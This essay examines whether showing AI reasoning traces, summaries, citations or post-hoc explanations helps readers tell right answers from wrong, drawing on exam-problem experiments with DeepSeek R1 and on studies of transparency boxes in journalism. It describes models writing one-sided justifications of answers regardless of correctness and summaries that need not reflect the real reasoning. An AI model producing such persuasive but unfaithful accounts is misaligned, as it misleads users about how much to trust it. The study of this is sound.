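# Does Displaying AI Reasoning Produce Warranted Trust or Merely More Trust?

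## What AI systems display, and when it warrants trust

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions with text from a large language model, a program that has learned to write by training on very large amounts of text. Many also show some of the reasoning that came before the answer, a shortened version of that reasoning, or links to web pages. Companies market displayed reasoning as a tool for transparency, as Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues note in *Explaining Too Much?* (2026). A reader who cannot work out the answer alone has little else to go on. A useful display would lead people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, while a merely persuasive display would lead them to accept more of both.

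### One answer, four displays

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment that used a question from the entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. The question asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that shows its full reasoning, correctly chose π²/4 − 2, option A of four. The paper prints this answer alongside several kinds of text.

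When the model shows only its answer, the reader sees a letter and a formula. A reader who cannot do the integral can judge that answer only by what they know of the model's record on similar problems.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. R1's trace for this problem fills most of a page. R1 starts with a half-remembered symmetry rule, questions it ("But wait: Is that property always valid?"), and derives it from scratch by substitution. It then integrates by parts twice, compares the result with the four options, and ends with some lines about the format of the reply.

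A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace, which the user sees in its place. Palod and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, condense R1's page of reasoning into a few sentences. The summary omits the moment of doubt and the fresh derivation, and it replaces the integration by parts with the words "After performing the necessary calculations". A single sign error in that integration gives π²/4 + 2, which is option B, and a summary of that mistaken attempt could match this one almost word for word.

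With citations, the same answer would link to the pages it draws on, perhaps a textbook's section on the symmetry rule. Citation support means that the cited page says what the answer cites it for. Here, a link could support the rule but not the arithmetic that follows.

Another kind of display is the post-hoc explanation, a justification that a model writes after the answer already exists. Palod and colleagues gave a model the question and R1's answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. On screen, such an explanation can look just like a reasoning summary, and users usually can't tell which they are reading.

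### What assistants show in late 2026

The leading companies mostly withhold the full trace. According to OpenAI's developer guide as of November 2026, the company's API does not return the reasoning text, although customers pay for it at the same rate as the visible output. Developers can request a concise or detailed summary instead, according to reference text quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*.

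The content of these summaries varies a good deal. In July 2026 a user started the forum thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* and posted samples from one model working on one puzzle, how to find a counterfeit among twelve coins in three weighings. Through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user received only headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle". The paid programming interface returned whole paragraphs, but the one the user posted is mostly about presentation. It covers how to word the strategy and avoid ambiguity, and ends "It's crucial I communicate this clearly in the final answer." It contains nothing a reader could use to test whether the weighing strategy works. One user's samples cannot establish what is typical, but they show how little a "summary of the reasoning" can contain.

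Fernandes and colleagues describe ChatGPT's reasoning as a drop-down element that users can expand. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list two changes from October. GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still thinking and then add to it, so the reasoning no longer always comes first. In the Pro version, several agents can work on parts of a task in parallel, and users can open a record of what each one did. Users also pick a thinking level, whose label indicates effort but doesn't show any reasoning. The levels run from Instant up to Extra High and Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

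In May 2026, Palod and colleagues described Google and Anthropic as also showing what seem to be summaries. But according to a passage from Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, quoted in the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, about 5% of thought processes were long enough for a smaller model to summarize, and the rest were shown in full. According to the same discussion, Anthropic does not specify in its later reports whether this is still true. Open-weight models such as R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run, normally show full traces. Much of the research on traces uses these models for this reason, so its findings concern a kind of text that most users of commercial assistants never see.

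### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean an attitude or an act. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, distinguished the two by comparing what people tell pollsters with what they do. Britons said they distrusted hospital consultants and the police, yet they were cross when their operations were delayed and called the police when trouble threatened. The act is reliance. A person relies on an answer by accepting it or acting on it, whatever they say about trusting its source. O'Neill added that when people have no alternative, their conduct is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. The same caution applies to an employee who has a deadline and only one approved AI assistant.

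Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted, and doesn't depend on how many people trust them. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (2013), O'Neill called more trust a stupid aim, giving the example of people who placed too much trust in the fraudster Bernard Madoff and handed him their savings. O'Neill argued that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." Placing trust well means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. For example, O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

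*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a definition that an experimenter can apply. It uses the word "contract" for a particular thing that a person expects the system to do. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person's trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust, so that a change in the capability would change the trust as well. The paper gives the example of a model with an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because big budgets tend to pay for both. But if a user trusts the model because of its interface, someone could severely degrade the model's predictions and the trust would not change. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure trust, make the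 model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Other sources define these terms slightly differently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes "appropriate" from "warranted" trust, since a person can have the right level of trust for the wrong reason, such as trusting an excellent model because it has an attractive interface. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that trust is sometimes justified even when its object is not trustworthy. Trust in a single AI answer is warranted when it is based on, and varies with, how likely the answer is to be right, so warranted trust does not guarantee a correct answer. Someone who is 80% confident in answers that are right 80% of the time has judged their reliability perfectly but will still accept some wrong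 ones.

Jacovi and colleagues also explain why trust in a model as a whole is too coarse. A model that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, no better than a coin, can still warrant trust on some of them if its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern. The explanation doesn't make the model more accurate, but it lets a user trust the model on the kinds of case it handles well and not on the others. On their account, trusting that a model is correct means seeing what distinguishes its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

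### When a display counts as evidence

A display is evidence about an answer only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. Bayes's rule gives the exact form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(display | right) / P(display | wrong)

Odds are the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The prior odds are the odds a reader should hold before looking at the display, based on the model's record and the reader's own knowledge. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is how often right answers come with a display of this kind, and its denominator is how often wrong answers do.

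An answer that is 80% likely to be right has prior odds of 4 to 1. If the model writes equally fluent, orderly reasoning for right and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing that reasoning leaves the probability at 80%.

Suppose instead that a visible flaw, such as a step that contradicts an earlier one, appears in 40% of the traces that lead to wrong answers and 5% of those that lead to right ones. These figures are invented for illustration. A flawed trace has a ratio of 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, which cuts the odds that the answer is right from 4 to 0.5 and the probability from 80% to about 33%. A clean trace has a ratio of 0.95/0.60, about 1.6, which raises the probability to about 86%. Counting cases among 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, gives the same results.

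| What the reader sees | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw, for a reader who notices every flaw | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| A clean trace, for the same reader | 76 | 12 | 86% |
| A flaw, for a reader who notices half of them | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| An apparently clean trace, for that second reader | 78 | 16 | 83% |

The inattentive reader loses most of the benefit. A flaw is as informative as before when this reader notices it, but a trace that looks clean now justifies only three percentage points more confidence, and the reader notices no flaw in 16 of the 20 wrong answers. Better models may cause the same loss. If flaws appeared in only 10% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, a clean trace would justify no more than about 81% confidence, even for a perfectly attentive reader.

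Across the 100 answers, the attentive reader's probabilities still average 80%, but they are higher for the 88 with clean traces and much lower for the 12 with flawed ones. Evidence from a display should therefore shift trust from some answers to others without raising the average. If a display raises people's confidence in nearly every answer, either they underrated the model to begin with or they are responding to something other than evidence.

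Jacovi and colleagues hold that a person gains trust from a model's reasoning only by understanding the true process behind the answer and finding that it matches their idea of good reasoning. The likelihood-ratio test is less strict on this point because it does not require the display to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. A post-hoc explanation might still be evidence if wrong answers were harder to defend and their defences more often had flaws. Faithfulness still affects the ratio indirectly, since an unfaithful account can leave out the step that went wrong.

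### How a display can move trust

The content of a display may help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, as the flaws do in the worked example. This works only if the text differs between right and wrong answers and the reader responds to that difference. If a trace contains a plain contradiction on its second page but the reader trusts the answer because the trace is long, that trust is unwarranted, even though the display contains evidence about the answer.

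A display may instead make an answer easier to check. R1's trace gives the antiderivative of x² cos x as (x² − 2) sin x + 2x cos x. Finding that expression takes two integrations by parts, but anyone who knows school calculus can differentiate it in two lines and confirm that the result is x² cos x. A link to a source makes a factual claim easier to check in the same way, because the reader doesn't have to search for the source. The display need not look different for right and wrong answers, because the evidence comes from the result of the check.

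O'Neill's account of trust relies heavily on this route. O'Neill argues that publishing large amounts of information has done little for public trust, and that people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a particular source and run some checks on it. Citing a source does not count as checking. A possible exception is the shop in O'Neill's 2013 talk that takes back socks with no questions asked. By making itself vulnerable to its customers, the shop gives them good evidence that it is trustworthy, even if they never return a sock. One could argue that a company makes itself vulnerable in a similar way when its AI system's answers include links. The argument is weak unless enough readers open the links and the company suffers some harm when they find a bad one.

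The mere presence of a display may also act as a cue to trust. Fernandes and colleagues point to earlier research on "placebic" explanations, justifications with no informative content, which could influence people's trust in a system. Such a cue has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any trust it adds is unwarranted, though it can happen to improve a reader's judgements. Suppose a wary reader accepts half of a model's answers at random. If the model is right 80% of the time, the reader judges 50 answers in 100 correctly. A cue that raises acceptance to 70%, still at random, increases that to 62. If the model is right 30% of the time, the same cue reduces correct judgements from 50 to 42.

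## Measuring whether readers judge better or only believe more

Many experiments on AI displays ask people how much they trust the system, usually on a seven-point scale. One rating covers all of the system's answers, right and wrong. It goes up whether people learn which answers deserve acceptance or just become more willing to accept any answer, so the rating alone can't distinguish a useful display from a persuasive one.

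Ratings also predict people's behavior only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed its advice, which means it accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance on the system. A display that led more readers to check the evidence might therefore lower reported reliance.

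Explanations can change how people use AI advice without changing how much they trust it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, gave one group AI advice alone and another group the same advice with the most influential words highlighted. When people's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, highlighting raised the share who switched from 30% to 39%. Mean trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it. People can also notice that an assistant is unreliable and still be persuaded by it. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated the frequency of an unreliable assistant's errors at 5.6 out of 7, against 3.0 for a helpful assistant. The unreliable assistant still persuaded them in 61% of cases on the final trial, significantly more than chance.

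Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. They argue that trust ratings do not measure this, and that researchers have not yet agreed on a behavioural measure to replace them.

### Two acceptance rates

Any such measure needs answers that the experimenter knows to be right or wrong. Right-answer acceptance, H, is the share of right answers that people accept, and wrong-answer acceptance, F, is the share of wrong answers that they accept. An ideal reader has an H of 100% and an F of 0%. For someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, H equals F, whether both are 20% or 90%.

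The simplest measure of discrimination is the gap H − F. Signal detection theory offers a more refined one. Suppose that each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how convincing it is, and that right answers are somewhat more convincing on average. The reader accepts every answer that clears a certain bar. If the impressions left by right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

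d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Raising or lowering a reader's threshold for believing an answer changes z(H) and z(F) by the same amount, so their difference, d′, stays the same. A d′ of 0 means the reader does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

For example, a reader who accepts 69% of right answers (H) and 31% of wrong ones (F) has a d′ of 1. If the reader then lowers the threshold for accepting an answer by half a standard deviation, H rises to 84% and F to 50%, but d′ is still 1. This is a pure acceptance shift, in which the reader accepts more answers without getting better at telling right from wrong. The average of z(H) and z(F) measures such shifts, and here it rises from 0 to 0.5.

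Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using this theory to study how people catch faulty AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and used the advice too little, given that the AI was right 77% of the time.

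A user may care more about a different number, the share of accepted answers that turn out to be wrong. Palod and colleagues call this false trust. If p is the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are right, then

false trust = (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F]

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If p is the share of all answers that are right, someone who accepts answers at random has a false trust of 1 − p. The measure doesn't count right answers that people reject, so a reader who accepts almost nothing can have a very low false trust.

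### Changes of mind

H has a weakness too, because it credits people for accepting right answers that they would have reached without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore had participants decide, see the advice, and decide again. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched answers when they started wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they started right and the AI was wrong.

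In the experiment with highlighted words, 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without highlighting, participants mostly kept their first answer, switching to the AI's in 30% of the cases where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% relative self-reliance in this group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants kept their first answer almost as often when the advice was right. With highlighting, the switching rates were 39% and 31%. The gap between them grew by about seven percentage points, but each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the increase has a standard error of about six. The result is consistent with participants either getting better at telling right advice from wrong or simply accepting more advice of both kinds.

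Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that asking for a first answer may anchor people to their initial guess, and that many real decisions include no such step. Some readers also have no first answer to give, such as those who can't do an integral. But first answers do provide a useful benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses people's own predictions to calculate how well they could have done by optimally combining those predictions with the AI's.

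### Why the AI's accuracy matters

A reader judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The share of correct judgements is therefore

judgement accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

Suppose that a display raises H and F by the same amount, δ. The reader gains pδ from accepting more right answers and loses (1 − p)δ from accepting more wrong ones. The net change is

pδ − (1 − p)δ = δ(2p − 1)

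This general rule explains the earlier example of the wary reader who accepts more answers at random. Suppose a display raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 10 points. Judgement accuracy does not change if the AI is right half the time, but rises by 8 points if the AI is right 90% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues published an equivalent result for people who cannot tell good recommendations from bad. These people's expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of recommendations they accept, at a slope of 2p − 1, where p is the AI's accuracy.

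Judgement accuracy alone can thus fail to show how a display has changed people's decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an AI is right 70% of the time and two kinds of explanation each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. People given one kind accept 43% of right answers (H) and no wrong ones (F), while people given the other accept 86% of right answers and every wrong one. In small experiments, people can also outperform the AI by luck. If seven of ten recommendations are right, a person who accepts seven at random has an 18% chance of doing better than the AI alone.

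*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to AI advice raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper explicitly does not count the higher score as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

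Experimenters often fix the AI's accuracy at 50%. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was right on 86% of reviews, but they selected the reviews so that participants saw it succeed on only half. Palod and colleagues also chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers, arguing that with a near-perfect model false trust would be rare and every display would seem to work. This is a sensible way to measure F, which requires many wrong answers. But at 50% accuracy, an acceptance shift that would help users of a more accurate model does not improve judgement accuracy, and measured false trust is far higher than those users would experience.

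Such experiments differ greatly from actual use. Palod and colleagues took all their problems from JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. According to NDTV's *IIT Kharagpur Student Trials ChatGPT o3 On JEE Advanced Mock Test*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 327 out of 360 on a mock version of the 2025 exam. Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank* describes a ByteDance study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored every human candidate. The best models are now well ahead of both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

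High accuracy doesn't make acceptance safe when the remaining errors do serious harm. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Raising H and F by the same amount then does more harm than good whenever k is greater than p/(1 − p). This threshold is 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. k is probably below the threshold for a student checking homework, but it may be far above it for a nurse checking a drug dose. For the nurse, a display that raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike would be dangerous even if the model was almost always right. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) makes the same point using signal detection theory, in which the best cutoff for accepting an answer depends on the payoffs.

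Applying H and F from one experiment to a more accurate model also assumes that neither rate changes, which is doubtful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people received feedback as they went, and a helpful assistant persuaded them in 80% of disagreements on the first trial and 95% on the fourth. For an assistant with a mixed record, the rate fell from 77% to 54%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that human labellers missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed over half when 10% of items were targets. If readers miss AI errors in the same way, F will rise as models improve, and an experiment in which half the AI's answers are wrong will underestimate the share of a better model's errors that readers accept.

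### Five displays on exam problems

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online, looking for people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

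The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Three groups also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of it, or a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct. The fifth group saw arguments for and against the answer, which Palod and colleagues compare to peer review, where referees list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides. For the integral described earlier, which R1 got right, the arguments against the answer list mistakes a solver could make, such as a sign error, but don't identify any in R1's answer.

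| Display | H | F | d′ | False trust | Correct judgements, AI right 50% of the time | Correct judgements, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 47.3% | 53.1% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 41.9% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 43.6% | 57.5% | 64.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% | 58.0% | 70.8% |
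| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 40.9% | 60.4% | 66.2% |

H, F and false trust are Palod and colleagues' figures. The d′ values and the last two columns are this reference's calculations from H and F. The paper's accuracy figures differ from the 50% column by up to 1.3 points because its tables do not match exactly. Using its alternative rates changes the trace's d′ by less than 0.01.

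Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided display helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures suggest otherwise for the trace, which raised H by almost 15 percentage points over the answer alone without changing F. The trace's d′ is also slightly higher than the two-sided display's. They write in the introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust, but false trust was highest for the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which made a bare answer hard to judge. They also describe the two-sided display as the only one that raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but the summary did both too, by smaller amounts.

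The paper's reading has some support. People who saw traces still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so the traces did not help them catch errors. They also judged more answers correct overall, 64.5% against 57.3% with the answer alone. In signal detection terms, the trace improved discrimination but also lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer, and the two effects cancelled out for wrong answers. The two-sided display kept overall acceptance at 57.3%, but people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The one-sided explanation comes closest to the paper's description, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers (F) as well as right ones (H), though H rose by much more.

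All of these differences may be partly chance. Each rate comes from about 100 judgements (the figures for the answer alone and the two-sided display are consistent with 96 judgements from 24 people). A rate near 60% therefore has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has one of about 7. The 95% interval for the trace's effect is roughly 2 to 28 points on H and −14 to 14 points on F. The difference in d′ between the trace and the answer alone is 0.42, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, and the interval for the two-sided display is similar.

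Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every judgement as independent. Each person contributed four judgements to each rate, and half the judgements in each rate come from just two problems. The experiment can't establish that traces inform readers, and it provides even weaker evidence that they don't. Detecting a difference in d′ of this size with 80% probability would take about 80 people per display, or more after allowing for repeated judgements.

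The last column of the table shows how much the choice of 50% accuracy matters. With a model that is right half the time, the two-sided display leads to more correct judgements than the one-sided explanation. If H and F stayed the same, the order would reverse once the model was right more than about 64% of the time, because the one-sided explanation leads people to accept more right answers. Yet at 90% accuracy, every group would do worse than someone who simply accepted every answer. At that accuracy, with a d′ of 0.57, a reader who cared only about maximizing correct judgements should reject about one wrong answer in 5,000. A display this weak is useful with an accurate model only when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

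### Familiarity and perceived helpfulness

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they immediately knew the answer judged R1's answers correctly 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 79.2% with the summary, but only 63.6% with the trace and 61.5% with the two-sided display. A long text may distract people who can already check the answer. But these groups are small. In the answer-only condition, people who knew the solution made fewer than 40 judgements, roughly a fifth of the total.

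For everyone else, the answer alone was the worst display. Participants who thought they might solve the problem with more time judged correctly 47.4% of the time with the answer alone, 61.7% with the trace and 64.0% with the two-sided display. Among people who couldn't solve the problem at all, accuracy was highest with the trace (58.9%, against 56.7% for the two-sided display) and false trust was lowest (43.9%, against 45.9%), although Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for this group. These differences of about two points are well within the noise.

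After each problem, participants also said whether the displayed text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations without access to how R1 reached its answer, so people's sense of understanding was evidently a poor guide to where an explanation came from.

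Whether participants found the trace helpful was also a poor guide to correctness. The published percentages for the trace fit whole counts, so the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) can be calculated separately. In the 113 cases where participants found the trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.2. In the 87 cases where they did not, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.8. Nearly all of the discrimination between right and wrong answers therefore came from cases where participants did not find the trace helpful. Palod and colleagues infer that people become worse at detecting errors as traces become more convincing. But participants judged the answer before they rated the trace, so some may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

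## What journalism found about explaining the process and naming sources

Journalists explained their methods and named their sources long before AI assistants did, and many newsrooms now do more of both, hoping to regain readers' trust. Most experiments on these practices measure whether readers rate a story or outlet as more credible. A few also vary whether the news is true, so they can test whether readers become better at telling true news from false.

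### The case for openness

The argument for showing how journalism is done is that people distrust the news partly because they can't see how carefully reporters work. Latvala (2023), in *The mirage in the trust desert*, collects several versions of this argument. Deborah Turness, the chief executive of BBC News, said in 2022 that the more people saw of its journalists' work, the more they would know they could trust it. The American documentary series Frontline published all 56 full-length interviews behind its 2017 film *Putin's Revenge*. These drew more than 300,000 views in four months, according to Nieman Reports' *Can “Extreme Transparency” Fight Fake News and Create More Trust With Readers?*, and visitors spent an average of 28 minutes with them, twice the average for Frontline's site.

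Frontline's interviews make its film easier to check, because a viewer who suspects that an editor cut a quotation unfairly can watch the whole exchange. Turness's argument relies more on the impression that visible effort makes. So does the transparency box, a panel beside a news story that explains why and how journalists reported it. A box may mention that a reporter interviewed twenty people, but readers can't listen to the interviews. If a careless outlet could write much the same box, the box is no evidence about the story. Latvala also objects that someone who distrusts an outlet has little reason to believe its description of its own methods.

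People say they want transparency when pollsters ask about it, but they seem to think about it less when nobody brings it up. In a 2018 Gallup poll that Latvala cites, 71% of American adults called a commitment to transparency very important in a news organization, although more said this about accuracy (89%) and fairness (78%). When the Swedish researchers Michael Karlsson and Christer Clerwall asked 82 people in 13 focus groups what makes good journalism, transparency rarely came up.

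### Three tests of the transparency box

Gina Masullo and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested transparency boxes in three experiments. In the first, 753 people read a story on a mock news site, and the box did not raise their ratings of the site's credibility. In the second, a more prominent box did raise credibility ratings among 599 readers of USA Today and the Tennessean. In the third, a less prominent box had no effect on 321 readers of three McClatchy newspapers, whether it appeared in the middle of the story or at the end. Latvala describes the combined results as mixed.

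The first two experiments became public in 2019 and received more favourable coverage. Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* reported that readers of the two real outlets rated those outlets higher on 11 of 12 qualities, including accurate, fair and reputable, if they saw the box. It also reported that people who saw the box on the mock site found the outlet more reliable. The research was sponsored by Trusting News, an American organization that trains journalists to earn trust. Its announcement, *“Explain your process” box improves perceptions of news organization*, encouraged newsrooms to add boxes and advised them on what to include.

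The gain on the mock site is weak evidence. People rated the outlet on 12 qualities, and Nieman Lab mentions an increase on just one. If the 12 ratings were independent and the box did nothing, there would be a 46% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test. The true figure is lower because ratings of a single outlet tend to rise and fall together, but the journal article's conclusion that the box had no effect on credibility is safer. Because ratings move together, the gains on 11 qualities at the real outlets are also closer to one finding than to eleven. One of those qualities was "transparent", and explaining its reporting makes an outlet more transparent almost by definition.

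The same team tested a box that pointed readers of a partisan story to a story with the opposite slant. Among 791 people, it changed none of the 12 ratings. In a second test with 442 people, two ratings improved, but the gain in fairness disappeared in some analyses. The researchers called these results inconclusive and did not recommend the box.

Nieman Lab's *Maybe greater transparency can increase trust in news* (2020) reported that only 33.7% of readers in the McClatchy experiment remembered the box when it was in the middle of the story, and 21.2% when it was at the end. Yet most people who saw the box on its own said that it would increase their trust in a news organization, so a newsroom that only asked its readers would have expected the box to work.

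So few people noticed the box that the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. If 27% noticed it, and it raised credibility by 0.3 standard deviations among them, the average gain would be only 0.08 standard deviations. Detecting a gain that small with 80% probability would take about 2,400 people in each group, but the whole experiment had 321. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how readers respond to a box they have read.

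Prominence may explain the one success, but so may other differences between the experiments. The successful box was shown to regular readers of familiar news sites, while the first experiment used an outlet that nobody had heard of. Masullo and colleagues conclude that a box must be very prominent to work. To isolate the effect of prominence, researchers would have to show large and small boxes to the same kind of readers on the same site.

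### Other experiments on openness

Curry and Stroud (2019) report the most encouraging result outside this series in *The Effects of Journalistic Transparency on Credibility Assessments and Engagement Intentions*. They gave 1,182 American adults articles with or without several additions, including details about the reporter, a section on the story behind the story, and footnotes. The additions raised the news organization's credibility and people's intentions to engage with it on all three topics tested and regardless of political ideology, though the effects were not large.

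These readers probably had not examined the extra information. Only 32 of the 613 people who received it (about 5%) interacted with the features, according to Keith Norambuena, Reis Farina and colleagues (2023) in *Watching the Watchdogs*. For those 32 people alone to raise the average rating by even a tenth of a standard deviation, their own ratings would have had to rise by almost two standard deviations on average. Most of the gain probably came from people who noticed the features or read what was visible without clicking. A sloppy outlet could add the same features and might gain just as much.

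Other researchers mostly found no effect. In Sweden, Karlsson, Clerwall and Nord (2014) tested readers' comments, disclosures of the journalist's values, and explanations of how and why the journalist wrote an article. Latvala summarizes their result as virtually no effect on credibility, though Keith Norambuena and colleagues cite the same paper for a positive effect of explaining the journalist's stance. *The more, the better?*, by Henke, Holtrup and Möhring, reports two online experiments in Germany with 2,262 people in total, one about a local newspaper and one about a national one. Openness did not affect the credibility of the articles or the newspapers. This is stronger evidence against a large effect than the McClatchy result, because the samples were much bigger.

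The effect on credibility can also depend on the story or even be negative. Latvala describes an experiment by Peifer and Meisinger (2021) in which boxes raised credibility with one story but not with another. In an earlier experiment by Tandoc and Thomas (2017), readers found stories less credible when they came with information about the author.

One possible reason for so many null results is that readers overlook or forget what newsrooms disclose. Koliska (2022), in *Trust and Journalistic Transparency Online*, found that transparency features did not appear to increase trust, then ran a second experiment to find out why. Readers said they valued transparency but had trouble recognizing and recalling it in an article they had just read.

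Getting readers to look at an explanation may not be enough to increase credibility. *Designing for Trust* describes a laboratory experiment that tracked the eye movements of 90 people. A high-contrast box and a design that presented the same kind of information without a box both drew their attention. Reading the information sometimes affected what people thought of the reporting ethics, but it did not significantly change credibility. A sample of 90 could easily miss a small effect. Based on research with the University of Georgia, Trusting News now advises journalists to weave explanations into the story itself.

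*The Search for Credibility* (Wojdynski and Varnum, 2023) reached a more positive conclusion from another eye-tracking study. The Trust Project, which promotes standard "trust indicators" for news sites, funded the study. The researchers told 79 people that they would be asked about credibility, then had each of them read two investigative articles and browse the news site for three minutes. Even with this warning, people spent an average of 72 seconds on articles and only 26 on pages about the outlet's policies and standards. Those who looked longer at links about journalistic practices, or at the policy pages, rated the articles as more credible.

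Wojdynski and Varnum's design can't establish their claim that seeing the indicators "led to a positive impact on credibility". Everyone read real articles with the indicators in place, so there was no comparison group, and people who already liked an article may have explored the site more. The result for the practice links was also only just significant (p = 0.047), in an analysis that included several other measures of where people looked.

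### Why the results disagree

Readers' prior attitudes are one possible explanation for why some respond to a box and others don't. Henke and colleagues found that scepticism towards the media and involvement in the topic predicted credibility ratings better than openness did. That explains why some people give higher ratings than others, but not necessarily why their responses to a box differ. Keith Norambuena and colleagues cite a study by Karlsson (2020) in which transparency features raised credibility among people who already viewed the news media positively. If this pattern is general, openness mainly strengthens existing trust, which might also explain why the box worked on regular readers of USA Today and the Tennessean. But Masullo and colleagues tested whether their boxes worked better on people with more trust in the news and found no difference, and McClatchy's regular readers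 did not respond at all.

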